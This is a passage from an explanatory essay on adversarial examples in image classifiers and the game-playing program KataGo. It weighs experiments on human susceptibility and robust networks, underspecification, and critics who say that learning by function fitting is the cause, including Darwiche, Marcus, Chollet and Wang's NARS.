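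The method also succeeded 55% of the time on ordinary photographs from the internet and social media. In a test at length 20, people's error rates hardly changed as viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

Gaziv's team call these short routes between categories "wormholes". However, a perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is more than the largest change allowed in the omelette experiment. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet in 2013 would have an average length of only about 2.5 in pictures of this size.

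To compare people with networks more fairly, the team tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained from a different random start. People typically needed a change about twice as large as that network did for the same effect. By this measure, robust networks are much closer to people than standard ones.

### Robust networks still draw different boundaries

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robust network that can find changes that matter to people has also learned the same categories as people. It uses images designed to make robust networks disagree.

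In one experiment, researchers took four robust ImageNet classifiers and, for each pair, searched for images that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes. They used an image generator to keep the images fairly natural. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and each of the 1,008 images received ten answers.

People mostly agreed with one another. The other participants' majority answer predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images designed to make two networks disagree, the networks' predictions matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

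These last figures are less bad than they sound, because the four scores must average about 50%. The two networks behind an image always disagree about it, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four networks matched people's answers much better than the others did. A network with the same category boundaries as people would have scored far above 50%, and the others would have scored below 50%.

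Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the images, are a better guide to robust networks in general. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. But the images were selected because robust networks disagree on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also cites evidence that robust networks make different errors from people.

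These results are compatible with the wormholes. To find a change that turns a dog into a bird for people, a network needs to share only some of the features that people use. It doesn't have to place the whole boundary between dogs and birds where people do.

### Nobody can compute gradients through a brain

An attack on a network uses the exact gradient of that network's loss, but nobody can obtain such a gradient for a person. Estimating one by changing each pixel value in turn would take 150,528 answers for a single picture, or almost 42 hours at one answer per second. Most of these answers would be useless, because a tiny change to one value would rarely alter what the person says.

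All the experiments test whether perturbations transfer from networks to people. Failure to transfer is weak evidence of robustness. Nakkiran's attack, for example, hardly ever transferred to a newly trained network, but that network came from standard training, so an attack made for it would almost certainly have succeeded. People tested only with perturbations made for networks could look robust for the same reason.

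Salvatore and colleagues allow for this when they compare networks with human vision. They write that networks are nowhere near as robust, and add that "at least" the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Gaziv's team likewise describe their results as lower bounds on how easily people can be influenced, because their networks are imperfect models of the brain.

The tests with random changes can't settle the matter either. A random perturbation of length 30 in 150,528 dimensions typically moves the picture only about 0.08 in any given direction. If a person's decision boundary were flat and only 0.5 away from a photograph, random perturbations of length 30 would cross it about once in 20 billion attempts, so an experiment with 119 people would almost certainly miss it. Standard networks withstand random noise for the same reason, even though they make errors on images very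 close to the original.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that the eye sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze, so a fine pattern there may never reach the brain. But the omelette experiment found an effect with pixel changes of two levels out of 255, so very small changes can reach the brain and influence a choice.

Better models of the brain might make stronger attacks on people possible. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) creates images near a network's category boundaries, where people often disagree. Training networks further on people's answers raised their accuracy at predicting those answers by about 4% for the group and about 2% for individuals. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses brain scans to examine models of the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It finds brain-like directions of change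 in robust models but not in standard ones. Neither approach comes close to giving an attacker the gradient of a person's judgement.

### Looking again

The networks in these experiments process a picture once, in one direction. People move their eyes, later stages of their vision send signals back to earlier ones, and they can notice that something looks odd and think about it. It might be fairer to compare an unhurried person with a network combined with some form of checking, as KataGo combines its network with search. Search corrected many of KataGo's errors, but not all.

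Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their images seldom fooled people who had unlimited time. Feedback within the brain might make people fundamentally more robust, or people might be just as vulnerable but to different perturbations, which an attack designed on networks without feedback would not find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the attack would fail in either case.

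Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences that might explain the weak effect on people. Human experience is richer than a set of labelled photographs, people use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and they perceive depth and distinct objects. The team cites studies in which larger training sets, several simultaneous tasks, or feedback connections made networks more robust. So even if people are more robust than networks, comparing the two doesn't by itself show whether the cause is the training objective, the data or the architecture.

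### When human judgement defines the correct answer

People supply the correct labels for photographs, so it is hard to say what it would mean for people to be wrong about one. If adversarial examples were defined as inputs on which a model disagrees with human judgement, there could be none for humans.

Elsayed's team avoided this problem by taking the label that people gave the original photograph and assuming that the perturbation was too small to change it. A participant's answer after a glimpse counted as a mistake if it differed from that label. This is reasonable as long as people with more time still give the original label. It would not work for images that fool people however long they look, and the team acknowledges that studying those would need a better standard than human labelling.

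The wormhole experiment is close to that situation. If most people see a bird in what used to be a photograph of a dog, and still see it when they look longer, we could say either that the attack fooled them or that it turned the picture into one of a bird. On the second reading, people have made no error, and the experiment measures how much a picture must change before it shows something else. Bartoldson's testers found the same ambiguity in small CIFAR-10 pictures, where an attack within the usual limit sometimes changed the object into another one.

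The omelette experiment doesn't measure mistakes either, because both images show omelettes and neither choice is wrong. When the team asked people to classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few errors, even with the largest perturbations. The perturbations influenced a forced choice, usually without changing what people thought the picture showed.

Some tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on how things look to people. A ruler can show that two lines in an optical illusion are equally long, and the rules of Go determine who has won. An amateur can almost always defend against the ring attacks that beat KataGo, and this difference can't be an artefact of human labelling. But the adversaries trained against KataGo over a very large number of games, and nobody has trained one against a human player in the same way.

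## The argument that learning is more than fitting a function

KataGo trained on many ring attacks and still lost to new ones that an amateur can defend against. Some researchers think that failures like this come from too narrow an idea of learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training chooses a function by how well its outputs match a set of examples.
2. Many functions match the examples about equally well but give different answers elsewhere.
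3. A good match gives no reason to prefer the intended function to the others.
4. A system trained this way will therefore have blind spots wherever the examples don't constrain it.

The dispute is about how a learner arrives at its function, not whether it computes one. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, points out that a function from inputs to outputs can capture any behaviour, intelligent or not. A person naming photographs also computes a function.

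The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that training could produce a function with blind spots, not that it will. Networks classify most new photographs correctly, so something besides fit to the training examples must influence which function training produces, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the path that gradient descent takes.

### Weights that training never changes

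A linear example shows both how blind spots can arise this way and how easily they can go away. Suppose each image consists of a number u, which is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 3,000 further numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which are zero in every natural image. The classifier's score is

a·u + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₃₀₀₀v₃₀₀₀

The gradient of the loss with respect to cⱼ is proportional to vⱼ, which is always zero. Gradient descent therefore adjusts a and leaves every cⱼ at its random starting value. The classifier classifies every training and test image correctly, whatever those values are.

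The values still matter to an attacker. If a ends up at 1 and the starting values have a typical size of 0.05, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is

1 / √(1 + 3000 × 0.05²) = 1/√8.5 ≈ 0.34

With all the c's at zero, the distance would be 1. Weight decay would shrink the c's towards zero without reducing accuracy. So the training examples don't determine which function is learned, but a simple preference for small weights selects the more robust one.

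A second classifier trained from another random seed has different c's. The shortest perturbation that lowers the first classifier's score from 1 to 0 typically lowers the second's by only about 0.12. If all adversarial examples arose this way, they would hardly ever transfer.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same problem in full-sized systems. They look at the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, which they call a pipeline. It normally tries to minimise the predictive risk

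R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

where f is the model, ℓ the loss, and E the average over inputs X and labels Y from the training source. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same low risk. The team compares this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a whole family of exact solutions. A test set from the same source can't tell the models apart, so the pipeline in effect picks one arbitrarily.

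To detect underspecification, the team trained models that differed only in details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, and kept those with equal test accuracy. They then ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Some stress tests compare accuracy across subgroups, some use data from a different source than the training data, and some alter individual inputs to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. An adversarial attack is an extreme case of this last kind. The team found underspecification in every application they studied, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

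D'Amour and colleagues' evidence is that the models differed from one another in stress tests. If the models had all got worse in the same way, the cause would more likely be what they call a structural failure, where the best model for the training data is the wrong one for its intended use. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on them.

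The distinction exposes a gap in the argument from fit, which assumes that the intended function and its rivals fit the examples equally well. In a structural failure, a rival fits them better. D'Amour and colleagues cite the work of Ilyas's team on non-robust features as a case of this. In the example with two Gaussian classes, too, the fragile rule makes the fewest errors on unaltered points.

Transfer helps to distinguish underspecification from structural causes. An adversarial example that works on one network but fails on copies trained from other seeds seems to result from underspecification, and Nakkiran's specially constructed examples behave this way. Examples that fool nearly every network seem to have a structural cause. This test isn't conclusive, because networks with the same architecture and training method may share a bias that leads them all to the same arbitrary solution.

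The effect on accuracy should also differ. Removing a feature that really predicts the label should lower ordinary test accuracy, but D'Amour and colleagues suggest that ruling out bad solutions in an underspecified pipeline need not. Robust networks on CIFAR-10 are less accurate on unaltered images, which suggests that at least part of the problem is structural, although some of the loss came from too little data and too small a network.

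### Universal approximation

A tempting answer to the argument is that neural networks can represent any function we might want. The lecture notes Temple University's *Learning as Approximation* state that some three-layer network can approximate any function, "though to find one is not easy". In the usual version of the theorem, f is a continuous function on the cube of possible images, and τ is any error we are willing to tolerate. A large enough network g then exists for which

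|g(x) − f(x)| < τ for every x in the cube

This covers every possible image, including those an attacker would construct. If there is a continuous function that classifies photographs robustly, some network approximates it as closely as we like.

But the theorem only shows that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it or that it would fit on any computer. It also applies to functions we don't want. A continuous function can agree with f on all the training and test images but be wrong a short distance from each of them, and some network approximates that function just as well. The theorem therefore strengthens the claim that many functions match the examples, and gives no reason to expect training to find the intended one.

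### Functions, models and programs

Darwiche contrasts two ways of recognising a dog in a hat. A model-based system represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it, while a function-based system fits a function from the pixels to the answer. He accepts that function fitting works remarkably well on some tasks that people associate with thinking, and concludes that those tasks are simpler than researchers had assumed.

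Darwiche mentions that small changes to an image can stop a network from recognising an object, but argues that the importance of such errors depends on the standard used to judge the system. Early researchers in machine translation judged a system by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, whereas people who want the gist of a foreign web page judge it by how far it is above 0%. Similarly, a camera that focuses on faces is useful even if it fails on distorted faces, because people seldom distort their faces. On this account, adversarial errors persisted partly because they were tolerable in the first commercial uses. Darwiche objects to the imbalance between using function fitting and thinking about it, but does not ask anyone to give it up.

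Other papers make a similar distinction. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) links Darwiche's "function-based" to "model-free", a term used by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. It adds that a system can also learn within an explicit model, for example by estimating the weights on known relations between variables. So someone who rejects function fitting need not reject learning from data. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) compares learned functions to fast, intuitive thinking and model-based solvers to slow, analytical thinking, and argues that robust, general systems will need to combine the two.

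In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten concerns about deep learning and concludes that it must be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. Most of these concerns are not about adversarial examples. According to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), they include the need for large amounts of data, trouble with hierarchical structure, and the inability to tell causation from correlation. Marcus wants researchers to explore unsupervised learning, symbol manipulation, and hybrids that combine symbols with neural networks.

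François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, makes more direct use of adversarial examples. His 2017 Keras Blog post *The limitations of deep learning* describes a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations. He compares a trained network's transformation of its input to the uncrumpling of a paper ball, where the ball is the data manifold and each layer makes one small movement. He cites the panda that a network labels a gibbon as evidence that such models are brittle and that their mapping differs deeply from human perception. In his view, networks learn to match training inputs to targets point by point, and so achieve only "local generalization".

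He argues that people can handle situations much further from their experience than networks can. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can work out the trajectory from physics and succeed within a few attempts. He proposes moving towards systems that learn reusable computer programs and can reason with them.

Some of Chollet's claims are too strong. He writes that a network's mapping quickly stops making sense when inputs differ even slightly from the training data, but networks cope with new photographs and a good deal of random noise. The small changes that fool them lie along particular directions, which a general shortage of nearby examples does not explain. He also wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working code, but language models now write a great deal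 of code. His failed prediction shows that it is risky to infer what a system can't do from the fact that it fits a function. It doesn't refute his point about the panda, since a system can do well on ordinary tasks and still make errors that only a search would find.

Go is a partial test of the proposal to add models and reasoning. Darwiche stresses that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion, combined neural networks with search and other established techniques. KataGo is the same kind of hybrid, and searching with an exact model of the rules corrected many, but not all, of its network's mistakes about rings.

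### Learning as self-organisation

Pei Wang and Xiang Li attack the idea of learning as function approximation most directly in *Different Conceptions of Learning* (2016). They distinguish "algorithmic learning", in which an algorithm turns training data into a function that then performs the task, from "inferential learning", in which a system reorganises its beliefs by reasoning about its experience. Their example of inferential learning is Wang's own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System).

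NARS stores beliefs such as "birds fly" together with two numbers that record the evidence for them. If w is the amount of relevant evidence, w⁺ the part that supports the belief, and k a constant, then

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + k)

Suppose NARS observes that a canary called Tweety flies. Wang and Li explain that it can use the same rule of induction to generalise this to "canaries fly", "birds fly" or "animals fly". Later evidence then supports some of these generalisations more than others. The table shows invented counts, with k set to 1.

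| Belief | Cases observed | Cases that fly | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries fly | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Birds fly | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Animals fly | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The belief about animals loses priority because its frequency is low, and the one about canaries because little evidence supports it. NARS can keep several generalisations and revise them whenever new evidence arrives, whereas standard training ends with a single function. Keeping several postpones the choice between them, but the ambiguity remains because the first observation fits all three beliefs.

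Wang and Li cite the panda paper and another on fooling networks as evidence that learning algorithms make mistakes no human would make. They suggest this may be because training evaluates a network's intermediate layers only by what they contribute to the final output. Each layer maps its inputs into a new space, and two points that are close in one space may be far apart in the next. In NARS, by contrast, an inference rule produces every intermediate belief, and the system can test each one separately. They conclude that although NARS may make mistakes, "it will not make incomprehensible mistakes".

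The diagnosis fits the finding that a network's layers can greatly amplify a small change. But checking the intermediate steps wouldn't be enough if the attack exploits patterns that do predict the label. In NARS, a belief that a faint texture indicates cats could have high frequency and confidence, and there would be good grounds to keep it.

Images are also awkward for NARS. Wang and Li admit that lists of numbers are a natural way to represent sensory input, whereas NARS works mainly with sentences. If a neural network supplied the sentence "this is an airliner" for the altered picture of a pig, NARS would reason from the network's error. It might detect a conflict with other beliefs, such as one about where the picture was taken, but only if it had such beliefs.

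Wang and Li add in their slides that NARS never settles into a fixed mapping from input to output, because it keeps learning while it works. An attacker would therefore face a system that keeps changing, which could make errors harder to find without making them rarer, as happened with defences that only hid a network's gradient. A later paper, *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021), goes further and treats reasoning and learning as two aspects of one process.

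### Changing what the function has to fit

One reply to all these critics is that the fault lies in the training objective rather than in function fitting. Standard training minimises the average loss on natural images, and it does that well. If we also want correct answers near those images, we should put that into the objective. Adversarial training does this with the same kind of network and the same gradient descent, and it has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 74%. It is still function fitting, so fitting by itself can't be what makes a network fail under tiny changes to its input.

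People who take this view see adversarial examples as a reason to use better objectives and perhaps more computation, rather than a reason to reject neural networks. The "wormhole" experiments give this view some support. Perturbations computed on robust networks also changed what people saw, so these networks had apparently learned to use some of the features people use.

The critics can answer that adversarial training works only because people add knowledge that the examples don't contain. The method assumes that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any change that shifts each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, which no training image establishes. Even then, the networks get little protection against changes outside this limit.

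This answer shows that a good match to the original examples isn't enough. It is a much weaker argument for a different kind of learning, because a rival system would need extra knowledge too. Whether that knowledge enters through the loss, the architecture or a set of inference rules is a practical question. Putting it in the loss has worked fairly well for small changes to pixels, but nobody knows how to write a loss that covers the open-ended range of changes that leave a cat recognisable. An explicit model of cats might do better there, if someone could build one.

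### The problem of induction

Any finite set of observations is compatible with endlessly many generalisations. The problem of induction is the question of what justifies preferring one of them, and every learner faces it. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book about the theory behind NARS, accepts this, describing a system that has to predict the future from past experience that is "always insufficient for the purpose". The premises about fit therefore apply to NARS and to people as much as to networks.

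Learners differ in their inductive bias, the set of preferences that decides between generalisations that fit the evidence equally well. People have such preferences too, and these can cause errors. Wiyatno and colleagues discuss the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. One explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to interpret such lines as the corners of boxes, which helps them see depth in a room but makes them misjudge the lengths in a flat drawing.

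In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner connected adversarial examples with the problem of induction. He suggested that some non-robust features may be real patterns or useful artefacts. If so, it is not obvious that a network using them has learned the wrong function. A faint texture that reliably indicated disease in tissue samples would be worth using even if no pathologist could see it. The surgical ink predicted cancer just as reliably in the network's training images, but it would be useless in a clinic where the network examined patients before the doctor did.

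The texture and the ink differ in how the pattern came about and whether it will still hold where people use the system. Knowledge of causes can reveal this difference, but a good fit to the training images can't, which is a good reason to take Marcus's concern about causation seriously. This supports supplying or learning causal knowledge, though a fitted function could still be part of a system that does so.

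A function can be vulnerable to attack even when the pattern it uses is real. For example, a texture may be a real sign of disease and still be easy to forge. Relying on it may be reasonable if nobody can tamper with the images, but it is unsafe if somebody can.

### Support vector machines, trees and nearest neighbours

Other learners are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which suggests that the fault does not lie in deep networks or gradient descent. KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, an early reply to press coverage of adversarial examples, argued that many of the reported flaws affect nearly all machine-learning algorithms. Wiyatno and colleagues list support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the vulnerable learners.

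A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and the training problem for a linear one has no poor local solutions. A linear one can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Tanay and Griffin found when they forced one to fit every image in a training set that included pure noise.

Decision trees are a useful comparison because they have no gradient for an attack to follow. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether one pixel value is above 0.5, and outputs the answer at the end of the branch it reaches. An attacker who knows the tree can read off the thresholds.

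Suppose an image passes through 12 such questions about different pixel values, and the values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the usual budget of 8/255, an attacker can reverse any answer for which the value lies within 8/255 of its threshold. For thresholds away from the ends of the range, the chance of this is 16/255, or about 6%, per question. The chance that the attacker can reverse at least one of the 12 is

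1 − (1 − 16/255)¹² ≈ 0.54

Reversing an answer sends the image down another branch, which may end in a different class. Real pixel values are not independent, but the example shows that a tree can be fragile without adding up thousands of small effects.

A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't even have a training loss. It stores the examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Suppose the closest example of the right class is 9 away and the closest of a wrong class is 10 away, in perpendicular directions. The two examples are then √181, or about 13.5, apart, and the new image's distance from the plane midway between them is

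(10² − 9²) / (2 × 13.5) ≈ 0.7

A change of that length makes the wrong example as close as the right one, and a longer change makes the wrong example closer. The attacker may need a longer change still if other examples of the right class are nearby. The weakness comes from the small difference between the two distances, and no optimiser is involved.

These comparisons show that the problem isn't unique to deep networks, but function approximation may still be the cause. Wang classifies support vector machines as function approximation, along with neural networks, and decision trees and nearest neighbours also generalise from labelled examples to a single mapping. The critics could fairly reply that all these learners have the same fault. To test their claim, we need a system that learns in some other way.

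### Classifying by explaining the image

One candidate is a classifier that models how images of each class arise. In 2018, Schott and colleagues tried this on MNIST by training a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, they searched each model for the version of its digit that best explained the image, then compared the results. A faint pattern that could change a standard network's classification should matter less here, because it does little to make a 3 look like an image the model for 8 would generate. They reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST.

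This resembles what Darwiche means by using a model, but Schott's team also fitted the generative models to examples by minimising a loss. So the result is better evidence for changing what a network has to fit than for abandoning fitting. MNIST is also a very easy dataset, and success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

Modelling each class doesn't guarantee robustness either. In the example with two Gaussian classes, we can write down a perfect generative model, since each class is a bell curve with a known centre and spread. Choosing the class whose model makes the input more probable gives the fragile rule u + 40v. Even an exact model doesn't help when a small change in one measurement really is strong evidence for the other class.

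### What a test of the rival systems would need

The case for another conception of learning would be convincing if a system matched an ordinary network's accuracy on the same images and withstood stronger attacks. Equal accuracy matters because a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable but useless. The attacks would have to suit the system, because a search designed for networks could fail on a reasoning system for the same reason it fails on a decision tree.

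Wang and Li describe how NARS learns and why its mistakes should be comprehensible, but they report neither its accuracy on an image benchmark nor the result of any attack. Chollet's post recommends building systems that learn programs but does not present one. The prediction that such systems would be more robust may be correct, but neither work provides experimental evidence for it.

Supporters of NARS might object to judging it by whether its answers are correct. *A General Theory of Intelligence* holds that we should instead judge a learner by whether it makes the best use of its limited knowledge and resources. That is a reasonable standard for rationality, but it can't support the claim that NARS avoids a certain kind of mistake, because that claim is about its answers.

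In the same conference volume as Wang and Li's paper, Steunebrink and his co-authors propose a test that would suit both sides. They suggest increasing the interference with a system step by step and plotting how its performance falls. A sudden collapse, rather than a gradual decline, would show that the system is brittle. They add that a system with real understanding should detect the interference and report lower confidence before it fails. A standard image classifier does badly on both measures, because its accuracy collapses while the interference is still tiny and it is often very confident in its wrong answers. NARS attaches a confidence to every belief, so its developers could run the same test.
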